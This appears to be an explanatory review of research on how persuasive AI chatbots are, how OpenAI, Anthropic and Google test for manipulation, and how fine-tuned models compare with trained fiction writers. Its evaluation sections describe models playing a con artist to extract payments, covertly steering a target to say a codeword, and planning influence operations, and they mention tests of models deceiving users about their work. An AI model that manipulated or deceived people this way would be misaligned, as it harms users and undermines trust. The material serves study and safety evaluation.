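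The new participants differed slightly from the earlier ones, so the researchers gave more weight to the earlier participants who resembled the new ones. For example, if an advertisement moves conservatives by 12 points and liberals by 4, its average effect is 8 points in an evenly split group and 6 points in a group that is three-quarters liberal. The researchers' adjustment used ten characteristics and lowered the estimate from 9.7 points to 5.9. It could not correct for other differences between the groups or for events between March and August. The standard error also halved, from 1.6 to 0.8, even though reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise. With the unadjusted figure, the chatbots' lead would be 3.9 points, give or take about 3.4.

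The campaign advertisements were one video for each policy. The March study also tested a third issue, whether transgender people may use the restroom that matches the gender they live as. On that issue, the advertisement had an effect of 9.8 points, compared with 6.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2026 study left this issue out.

The chatbots also had a person's attention for several minutes, while the videos had it for less than one. In an experiment from December 2024, Chen and colleagues used a three-minute video of a teacher talking about undocumented students. The video raised support for the tuition policy by 15.7 points, and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it by 15.5. Five weeks later, the effects were 7.0 and 6.9 points. The 2026 study measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

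Advertisements usually achieve much less than these videos did. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an average effect of 0.7 points on people's choice of candidate, though that choice is probably harder to change than an opinion on college fees. An advertisement can also reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot. The 2025 study estimated that winning one supporter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with YouTube advertisements. But it assumed that a chatbot keeps its full experimental effect in real life and an advertisement keeps 1%, the lowest guess among 12 experts. At the experts' median guess of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per supporter.

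### Differences between the companies' models

In the August trial, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both policies. These are the November results, in percentage points.

| Side argued | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the tuition policy | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 |
| Against the tuition policy | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| For the wage increase | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
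| Against the wage increase | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| Combined (standard error) | 18.7 (5.1) | 15.6 (2.9) | 14.7 (4.2) | 11.8 (3.0) |

Most of the uncertainty in the combined figures arises because every model did much better in some rows than in others. It is large enough that chance could explain even the gap between Claude and Grok. Comparing the models within each row removes this source of uncertainty. Claude beat Grok in all four rows, and weighting each gap by its precision gives a lead of about 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. GPT-5 also beat Grok in every row, by about 3.8 points overall, with a similar standard error.

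Claude's lead over GPT-5 is less certain. The same calculation gives a lead of 2.8 points, which could be due to chance, and the two scored almost the same on the full five-point scale (0.576 and 0.563). The difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could also be due to chance.

All four models did better when they argued for a policy, which in both cases was the more liberal position. Models may argue that side better, but they also argued each side to different people, and conservatives on Prolific may be easier to persuade on these issues.

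### The information prompt

Hackenburg and colleagues had found in their conversation study that telling a model to lead with facts worked best. Chen and colleagues copied that prompt and found no overall benefit. The average hid large differences between models, again in percentage points:

| Model | Trial | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 |
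| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The clearest result is that OpenAI's models did worse with the information prompt. GPT-5's effect shrank whether it argued for or against either policy, and it fell from 28.4 points to 6.4 when the model argued for the wage increase. The gains for Claude and Grok are smaller and less certain. GPT-5 had the largest effect of any model in November with the plain prompt, so the ranking of companies depends partly on the instructions.

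The information prompt told the model to act as a canvasser, cite studies and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate the November conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. With this prompt, GPT-5's rating for naming sources and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8, but its rating for asking about the participant's own situation fell from 4.0 to 2.8. The ratings also suggest that it showed less warmth, made fewer moral appeals and hedged more. Claude's rating for asking about the participant's situation fell only from 3.8 to 3.5.

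Perhaps GPT-5 followed the new instructions so closely that it dropped much of what had made it persuasive. The researchers could not check this for GPT-4.1, because a fault kept them from recording its conversations. The same prompt made GPT-4.5 more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, so the problem does not affect every OpenAI model.

### Calls to action and rebuttals

To find strategies worth rating, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini small batches of conversations, told it which group had been more persuasive, and asked for likely reasons. They then had GPT-5.2 rate all 4,790 conversations and compared each rating with how far the participant's opinion had moved on the five-point scale.

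Urging the participant to act, for instance by calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association with movement. Each extra rating point was associated with 0.38 points more movement. Each extra point for argumentative framing (contradicting and rebutting the participant) was associated with 0.33 points less. Naming sources and numbers made almost no difference. The results hardly changed when the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and prompt.

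But participants were not randomly assigned to get a call to action, and a chatbot adapts to the person it is talking to. In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot arguing against the tuition policy wrote, "Great, glad we're on the same page!" and only then told the participant to contact their representatives. The call to action came after the participant agreed, so it cannot have caused the agreement. Rebuttals have the reverse problem, because a participant who keeps objecting gives the chatbot more to rebut.

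GPT-5's results are another reason for doubt. With the information prompt, its rating for calls to action fell by 0.61. If the association were causal, that would have reduced movement by 0.23 points, very close to the actual reduction of 0.24. But its rating for argumentative framing also fell, by 0.52, which by the same reasoning should have increased movement by 0.17 points.

GPT-5.2's ratings vary in quality. A research assistant rated 100 of the same conversations, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.91 for calls to action, 0.51 for argumentative framing and 0.11 for hedging. An experiment that randomly told some chatbots to end with a call to action would be a much better test of its effect.

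### Did more capable models persuade better?

Chen and colleagues argue that models improved because older ones had only matched advertisements and newer ones beat them. The March 2025 study used the same tuition video as the August trial, so the two sets of results can be set side by side, in percentage points with standard errors:

| Tuition policy | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign video | 19.1 (1.9) | 13.5 (1.3) |
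| Chatbots | 20.3 (1.9), Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.3 (0.9), average of four models |

The chatbots' effect was the same in both months. They pulled ahead of the video because it did worse in August, perhaps because that month's participants were harder to persuade. If so, the chatbots may have improved enough to make up for the difference. On the full five-point scale, though, their effect rose from 0.48 to 0.57, while the video's fell from 0.51 to 0.42. But the researchers had also changed the prompts, and the August chatbots wrote about twice as many words, so even a real improvement might have little to do with capability.

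The August and November trials allow a second check, because in both of them chatbots argued against the wage increase:

| Company | August model | Effect (points) | November model | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 13.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 14.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 10.2 |

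The November figures cover only people who had supported the increase, while the August figures cover everyone. Grok 4's effect fell by 2.5 points even though the model was the same both times, which gives some idea of how much this difference matters. Switching to Anthropic's and Google's new models changed the effect by less than that. Measured against Grok, GPT-5 did 4.8 points better than GPT-4.1, but the standard error is about 2.7, so this could be chance.

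Google's result is the hardest to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was a light, fast model and Gemini 3 was far more capable. Grok 4 had the smallest overall effect in November, although xAI had reported an outstanding score for it on a difficult exam of expert knowledge. Still, the three companies' new models came only months after their old ones, and a gain of 2 or 3 points would be easy to miss. The trials are consistent with a modest effect of general capability on persuasion, but they do not show the substantial increase the researchers describe.

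### Trials with 2026 models

In their 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders instead of videos. The models included newer ones, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and some older ones, and all used the information prompt. Together, the models moved political attitudes by about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary participants moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3.

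The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Practice against the AI and feedback on their own conversations raised their effect only to 9.7 points, an improvement that chance could explain. The AI's lead over these coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed. This also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The researchers think the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage, and it did predict persuasion well across groups of human and AI persuaders. But the AI was also writing less and replying more slowly, and the experiment cannot separate those effects from the effect of making fewer claims.

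Claude Opus 4.6 performed best among these models, which fits the Yale ranking. In a further experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

These trials also show no jump in persuasiveness from the newer models. GPT-4.5 reached 15.5 points with the same prompt in the 2025 conversation study, slightly more than the 13 points here. The issues and control groups were different, so the lower score is not evidence of a decline.

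The largest effect from a single conversation came from a pilot reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). A thousand Prolific participants either talked about an unrelated subject or had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations (the typical spread between participants) and the Chinese open model DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. The gap is suggestive, but chance could just about explain it. Claude also reasoned before answering and DeepSeek did not, so the pilot cannot show whether the gap came from persuasive skill or from the extra reasoning.

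## How AI developers test for dangerous persuasion

Before releasing a model, developers test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They usually publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI counted persuasion among these abilities until April 2025, and Google has done so since September 2025. Anthropic tests a narrower skill, running covert influence campaigns. In most of these tests, people say which text seems more persuasive, or another model plays the person being persuaded. Few of the tests resemble the trials in the last two sections.

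### OpenAI's tests with human raters

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It rated each model from low to critical on all four. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes the tests behind the persuasion rating of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

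The ChangeMyView test takes its name from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One poster, for example, thought that guests should take off their shoes by default. OpenAI gathered posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

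A model's score is the chance that one of its replies, chosen at random, gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. Suppose half of a model's replies get a 4 and half get a 5, while half of the human replies get a 3 and half get a 4. The model's reply is rated higher in three of the four equally likely pairings and ties in the other, so the model scores 75%, or 87.5% if a tie counts as half a win. An average lead of one rating point can therefore put a model near the 90th percentile of human writers.

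OpenAI had earlier placed GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at the 38th percentile. By December 2024, GPT-4o, o1 and two related models scored roughly between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI counted only scores above the 95th percentile as "clear superhuman performance" and rated o1's persuasion risk as medium.

The evaluators judged how persuasive a reply looked, and nobody measured whether it changed their own opinions. The human replies had also been written for other people. A reply that won over the original poster may look weak to a stranger, who may be more impressed by fluent writing. Because the forum is public, the models' training data may include some of the winning replies.

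In a second test, people read two short political messages as if on social media and chose the more persuasive one. Different models wrote the two messages from the same prompt, arguing for the same side. GPT-4o did best. Without its safety measures, o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons, which OpenAI called comparable to GPT-4o's rate but still lower. The released version of o1 refused to write the messages, so it has no result.

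o1 was the more capable model by most measures, with 92% on the English version of the general knowledge exam MMLU compared with GPT-4o's 89%. Yet it was no clear improvement on GPT-4o in either test with human raters. Post-training may be part of the reason, because OpenAI had given this version of GPT-4o more training on what users prefer.

### Models that play the victim

In OpenAI's other two tests, AI models talk only to each other. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the mark. OpenAI tells the mark that it has just received $100 and should use the money rationally, and tells the con artist to manipulate the mark into making a payment. Over 1,000 conversations, OpenAI measures how often the mark pays and what share of the available $100,000 it gives away.

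| Version of o1 | Conversations with a payment | Share of the money obtained | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety measures | 24% | 5% | About $21 |
| With safety measures | 27% | 4% | About $15 |

The released version persuaded the mark to pay more often than the other version, but for smaller amounts. Safety measures had clearly reduced both the frequency and the size of payments for the earlier o1-preview and o1-mini.

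In the word game MakeMeSay, the tested model gets a codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get GPT-4o to say it in conversation without arousing suspicion. GPT-4o learns about the game only at the end, when it has to guess the codeword. The tested model must not say the word first, and it wins if GPT-4o says the word but can't identify it afterwards. OpenAI ran 32 conversations per codeword and found that the o1 models did about 20% better than GPT-4o. It concluded that more intelligent models seem to do better at the game.

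A game is easier to use as a test because models may refuse to write propaganda but do not refuse to play the game. However, hiding a word in small talk is very different from changing someone's mind about a tax.

### Anthropic's comparison of Claude generations

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which tested how much written arguments changed people's views. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated the claim again. The 56 claims were about issues on which few people have firm views, such as rules for space exploration and emotional AI companions. Participants wrote some of the arguments, with a bonus for the most persuasive author, and five Claude models wrote the rest. The study had 3,832 participants.

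Anthropic divided its models into small, fast ones and large ones. In both groups, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. Claude 3 Opus, the newest large model, was nearly as persuasive as the human writers, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Anthropic described the improvement across generations as a scaling trend. But successive generations differ in training text and post-training as well as size, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the improvement.

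The control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their answers. This rules out careless answering as the main explanation for the measured changes in opinion. It is a weaker check on whether opinions drifted on their own, because a vague opinion about space ethics drifts more easily than a belief about a well-known fact. Such drift would inflate every model's score about equally, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the effects.

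The prompt that let the models invent facts and sources worked best of the four, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not find this advantage in conversations. Their larger trials, which had proper control groups, have largely superseded Anthropic's study. The study's published arguments are still in use as the dataset on which Dalmiere and colleagues trained their model.

### Do simulated targets predict effects on people?

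Anthropic also had models read the arguments in place of human participants and report how far their views had shifted. The models' scores did not correlate well with the human ones. Anthropic suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding to judge persuasion.

OpenAI's results also give reason for doubt. The o1 models beat GPT-4o when GPT-4o was the target, but human readers slightly preferred GPT-4o's political messages. The tasks were very different, so this is not a direct test, but it does mean that the choice of test can decide which model looks more dangerous. The choice of target also matters, because GPT-4o loses nothing when it gives away imaginary dollars. A more suspicious model in the same role could lower the scores of all the models playing the con artist.

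A model can predict human reactions if it has learned from enough of them. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model had learned from enough, and the replies it chose made the Llama models more persuasive to new people. That is much better evidence than a role-play with an ordinary chatbot. A developer could check how good its simulated target is by running the same ten or twenty models against the target and against people, then correlating the two sets of scores.

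Developers have a good ethical reason to test persuasion on simulated people, since it would be wrong to let a model cheat volunteers out of their savings as a test. Simulations are also inexpensive enough to repeat for every version of a model. A jump in a model's simulation score could justify a trial with real people, but a low score is poor evidence that the model is safe.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

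Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks that have a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to add to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

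The definition sets no numerical threshold. Whether the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 trials qualify depends on what Google counts as substantial and which contexts it has identified. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

Google sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model may be approaching the critical level. If a model passes this threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Before releasing a model that has reached the critical level, Google has to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In assessing whether they have, Google may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less protected. This could matter a great deal for persuasion, because several companies' models had broadly similar effects in the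 trials in the last section.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a randomised trial with three groups of human participants. One group has no AI, and the other two use a model that the researchers steer, explicitly in one group and less directly in the other. The researchers measure participants' attitudes before and after, and give them a chance to act to see whether their behaviour changes too. They study both efficacy (how well manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model manipulates). Of the developers' tests described here, this one is the closest to the academic trials, but it also measures behaviour, which most of those trials do not.

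### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. A risk now has to meet five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Persuasion probably fits the last criterion least well, since opinions can change back, as many did within a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

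OpenAI said it made the change because it already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards to support that ban. I-COM's *OpenAI*, a trade group's summary of the change, reports that the company would enforce its rules on campaigning and lobbying by monitoring use after release. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

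Later system cards reflect this change. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, assesses capabilities in three tracked categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), which do not include persuasion. The chapters on safety and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include tests of whether the model deceives its users about coding work or a broken search tool, but list none that measure how well it can change someone's opinion.

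Anthropic no longer focuses on measuring attitude change either. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. Anthropic tested a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. This version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. The results roughly follow general capability, although Opus 5.5 matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on many other tests. Running a campaign also takes planning and organisation, so a model could score well without writing especially persuasive messages.

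The same card reports that Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about influence operations less safely than Opus 5 did. That result concerns the model's willingness to help rather than its skill. Anthropic reports both results separately from the assessments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, where the main headings are chemical and biological weapons, AI research and misalignment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the system card for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, reports that this card also has a section on malicious influence campaigns. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

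European rules may lead companies to continue testing for persuasion even if they have dropped it from their own frameworks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to help companies comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. This means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. They report their assessments to the EU's AI Office but do not have to publish them in full, so a company may have tested for manipulation even if its system card does not mention it.

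### A threshold or a usage policy?

The main argument for relying on usage policy is that persuasion is not harmful in itself. Anthropic points out that health workers persuade people to live more healthily and politicians persuade them to vote. A usage policy can forbid fraud and still allow vaccination campaigns, whereas a limit on persuasive ability would affect both. Nobody knows what level of persuasiveness would be catastrophic, either. Even Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach its threshold, arguing that the harm would develop slowly and that society can defend itself.

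A usage policy works only if the company notices violations, and someone running a covert campaign can split the work into requests that each look like ordinary help with writing. Refusals are also unreliable. The released version of o1 would not write political messages in 2024, but a year later, in Chen and colleagues' trial, GPT-5 argued against people's views on the minimum wage. Rules for customers also do little about a model that manipulates its users without being asked to.

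Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reviewed the Claude card, objected strongly to OpenAI's decision. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he called including persuasion one of the best features of the framework's first version and noted that persuasion is no longer even a research category, OpenAI's label for risks that need more study. In Fortune's report, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This matters for persuasion too, because fine-tuning can make a model more persuasive.

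Persuasion has legitimate uses, which is a good reason not to hold back a model just because it argues well, but a much weaker reason to stop measuring how persuasive models are. A company can rely on its usage policy and still run a persuasion trial before each major release. Without a trial, it has little way of knowing whether the policy is still adequate.

### Fiction and jokes as risks

None of the three companies' frameworks lists creative writing or humour as a dangerous ability. Google's risk areas are weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. OpenAI came closest to testing humour when it compared political messages from models prompted to use strategies including sarcasm, disparagement, logic and attempts to go viral. It reported only an overall win rate for each model, so readers cannot tell whether sarcastic messages worked better than logical ones.

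The storytelling prompt failed in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversation study, which gives some support for leaving fiction out of these tests. But skill at fiction and jokes could matter more in a covert campaign, which has to invent believable people and write posts that strangers will choose to read and share.

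## Language models against trained fiction writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025; last revised November 2026) is a preregistered study that compared how trained writers and AI models imitated famous authors. Expert readers clearly preferred the human writing when the models worked only from a prompt, but they leaned towards the AI writing after the researchers trained one model on an author's complete works.

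### Prompting and fine-tuning

The human writers were 28 people from leading American graduate programmes, nearly all studying for or holding a master of fine arts (MFA) degree. Most had published in literary magazines. They imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Kazuo Ishiguro, Sally Rooney and Ernest Hemingway. For each author, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage from the author's books. The writer then wrote that passage in the author's voice, in 200 to 450 words. Writers earned $75 a passage and had no deadline. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total.

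In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. Each model wrote one passage per author, and the researchers paired every human passage with one from a model.

The fine-tuning condition covered 30 living authors and used only GPT-4o. The researchers bought each author's e-books and cut them into pieces of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised what happened in each piece. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's own words, keeping the contest passage out of the training. Each copy wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions, for 90 pairs in total.

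Readers compared passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. They judged quality by choosing the better written passage, and style by choosing the closer imitation of the author's original, which they were also shown. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 British and American graduates recruited through Prolific.

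### How experts and general readers chose

These are the shares of individual choices that went to the AI passage:

| Readers and question | GPT-4o, prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 19% | 43% | 19% | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 62% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Experts, style | 32% | 38% | 17% | 74% |
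| General readers, style | 53% | 54% | 45% | 80% |

When judging quality, experts chose the human passage over one from a prompted model 73% of the time, while general readers chose the AI passage 57% of the time. Fine-tuning the models made both groups more likely to choose the AI passage, but general readers still chose it more often than experts did. The two groups also ranked the three prompted models differently, with GPT-4o coming first for quality among general readers and tying for last among experts.

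Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the underlying percentages. After fine-tuning, the odds ratio for experts' choices on style is 8.16, which the researchers call an 8-fold preference. But experts chose the AI 74% of the time and the human 26%, a ratio of slightly less than 3 to 1. The odds ratio is larger because the statistical model counts every choice twice, once for the winning passage and once for the losing one, which squares the odds.

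The experts' preference for fine-tuned AI on quality is also less certain than its 95% interval of 52% to 64% implies, because the interval accounts only for differences between readers. All 270 of these quality choices involved the same 30 AI passages, so a few unusually strong or weak passages could shift the result. The researchers planned to account for differences between writing prompts too, but that statistical model did not run reliably. The preference on style, at 74%, is much further from an even split, so a similar shift would be less likely to reverse it.

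### The companion paper

The most often quoted figures come from a second paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. The paper covers the same 28 writers and 240 pairs as the first and prints some of the same expert comments. It is a second analysis of one experiment, so its agreement with the first paper is not a replication.

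Its percentages are higher because they count pairs, each decided by a majority of three experts, instead of individual choices. A majority vote enlarges a preference. If each expert independently has a 73% chance of choosing the human passage, at least two of the three will choose it about 82% of the time. Similarly, a 58% preference for the AI becomes about 62%.

The companion paper had only 131 general readers, five of whom voted on each pair. With prompting, the majority favoured the AI for quality in 56% of pairs, a lead that chance could explain, despite the abstract's statement that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing". The larger sample of 516 confirms a modest preference for the AI's quality but shows none for its style. After fine-tuning, the difference between experts and general readers was no longer significant in the smaller sample, but it was clear in the larger one.

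Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages written by people with passages written by AI, and 54% preferred the AI text. That is close to the result for general readers with prompting.

### What fine-tuning changed in the prose

One passage, in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, is about a man named Kant who comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows and finds that nobody minds. The prompted GPT-4o's version compared the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle and ended by explaining the point of the scene. All three experts preferred the human version. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's version had a crude, funny voice full of internet slang, and all three experts preferred it to the same human passage. One praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice".

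Oddly, Tulathimutte was also the only author whose style the fine-tuned models did not capture better than the human writers did. Across all readers and all three human versions, readers chose the AI passage as closer to his style 18% of the time, compared with 98% for Roxane Gay. Each author had only one AI passage, so these differences may reflect the passage more than the author.

AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, or one passage in 30. When the AI passages came from prompting, experts were less likely to choose passages with high detector scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helped by removing the quirks that make AI prose recognizable. This is plausible, but the scores add little evidence for it. The main detector gave most human passages a score near 0 and most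 prompted ones a score near 1, so its scores almost matched whether a human or an AI wrote the passage. Their link with the experts' choices therefore mostly reflects the experts' preference for the human writing.

The researchers also measured the share of each passage's words that belonged to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés, and the researchers kept only those that two of them had independently accepted. Passages with a higher share tended to have higher detector scores, with a correlation of 0.60. But clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between detector scores and experts' choices under prompting, and about 1% after fine-tuning.

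The fine-tuned models did not succeed by copying whole sentences. The researchers replaced any passage that repeated the original's wording. Short phrases from the author's books made up about 10% of the words in the Ishiguro imitation, the highest share, and none of the words in the imitations of five other authors.

### Two kinds of reader

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also compared readers' explanations of their choices. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the characters' motives.

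Experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67, while the 516 general readers scored between 0.08 and 0.26. The 57% preference among general readers is therefore a slight majority in a group whose members agreed little with each other.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar split across five collections of stories and ratings. Surface-focused readers, mostly without literary training, gave weight to features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, while holistic readers, mostly experts, cared more about qualities such as rhetorical variety. The lay readers came largely from two of the five collections, so the stories they read could explain part of the difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups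 the same pairs.

Even readers of the same kind may mean different things by "creativity". In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), 68 people rated the creativity of short synopses without being given a definition. Afterwards, 21 said they had judged the style, including vocabulary and fluency, and another 21 said they had judged how familiar or predictable the story was. A model trained to please readers who judge style could easily disappoint those who judge familiarity or predictability.

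### What the contest left out

The contest tested only part of what a fiction writer does. The summary supplied the characters and events, so nobody had to invent a plot. No passage was long enough to show whether a writer could develop a character or prepare an ending. Chakrabarty and Dhillon rightly argue that sustained fiction depends on the same sentence-by-sentence skill, but a novelist also needs other skills.

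Imitation may also favour a model. The human writers were mostly between 25 and 35, and they were writing in someone else's voice instead of one they had spent years developing. They could choose which authors to imitate and had probably read some of them already. Still, they received only 20 sample passages, while fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompt. One writer later admitted to treating the task partly as paid labour.

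GPT-4o also corrected the grammar, spelling and awkward phrasing of the fine-tuned passages, and the researchers generated a new passage if the first left out part of the summary. The human passages apparently received no such help, and one printed in the paper still has the misspelling "fanatasizing". Small errors like this could matter when experts are split 58% to 42%.

Readers preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of Ishiguro's style to imitations by graduate students. The comparison left out the imitated authors' own work because readers might have recognised it, so it does not show whether readers would prefer the model's imitation to Ishiguro's writing.

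US courts consider harm to an author's market when they decide whether copying books to train AI is lawful. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI text this popular and cheap could compete with the authors whose books were used to train the model. Training a model on one author's books and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost a median of $81, while the same number of words would cost $25,000 at the rate the study paid its writers.

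The $81 covers only computing, not the work of planning a book, joining hundreds of short passages into a story and editing the result. The low cost makes competition with human authors more likely, especially in genres where readers care less about who wrote the book. But nobody in the study chose a book to buy, so it did not measure lost sales.

### Longer fiction

Evidence on longer fiction is much thinner, and most of it compares AI systems with each other. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people read 15 complete stories, five from each of three AI methods. The best method, which gave the model a structured memory of its fictional world, scored 84.5 out of 100. A simpler method, which kept the whole story in the model's working text, scored 80.1 but did slightly better on the coherence of the fictional world. Individual readers' scores differed by an average of 7.5 points on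 plot and 9 on style, so a gap of about 4 points across five stories per method is weak evidence that the first method is better. An AI judge ranked the three methods in the same order but scored the stories an average of 5.7 points higher than the human readers did. Its scores for individual stories had a correlation of only 0.55 with the human scores.

*From Personas to Plot* (2026) used two AI judges to annotate stories of 20 and 100 pages. The researchers checked a sample of these comments against the stories and agreed with 85% of one judge's and 82.5% of the other's. This is good evidence that the judges' complaints were usually fair, but it does not show that they noticed the most important problems or that readers would enjoy a full 100-page story.

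*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Pageshift Entertainment trained to write books. The team started with a 14-billion-parameter model and about 6,000 public-domain books. They summarised each book scene by scene, chapter by chapter and as a whole, then trained the model to work in the opposite direction, turning a request into a plan for the book and the plan into chapters. Chakrabarty and colleagues had used a similar method with short passages.

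Zierstek and colleagues compared a small model's first chapters with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 360 prompts, using seven checks drawn from theories of narrative. A language model extracted information from each chapter, and fixed rules determined whether the chapter passed. The small model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven checks and Claude on four. Its chapters left an important mystery open 32% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each of the other two models. The researchers suggest that training a chatbot to answer questions and clear up confusion makes it worse at withholding information, which fiction often requires.

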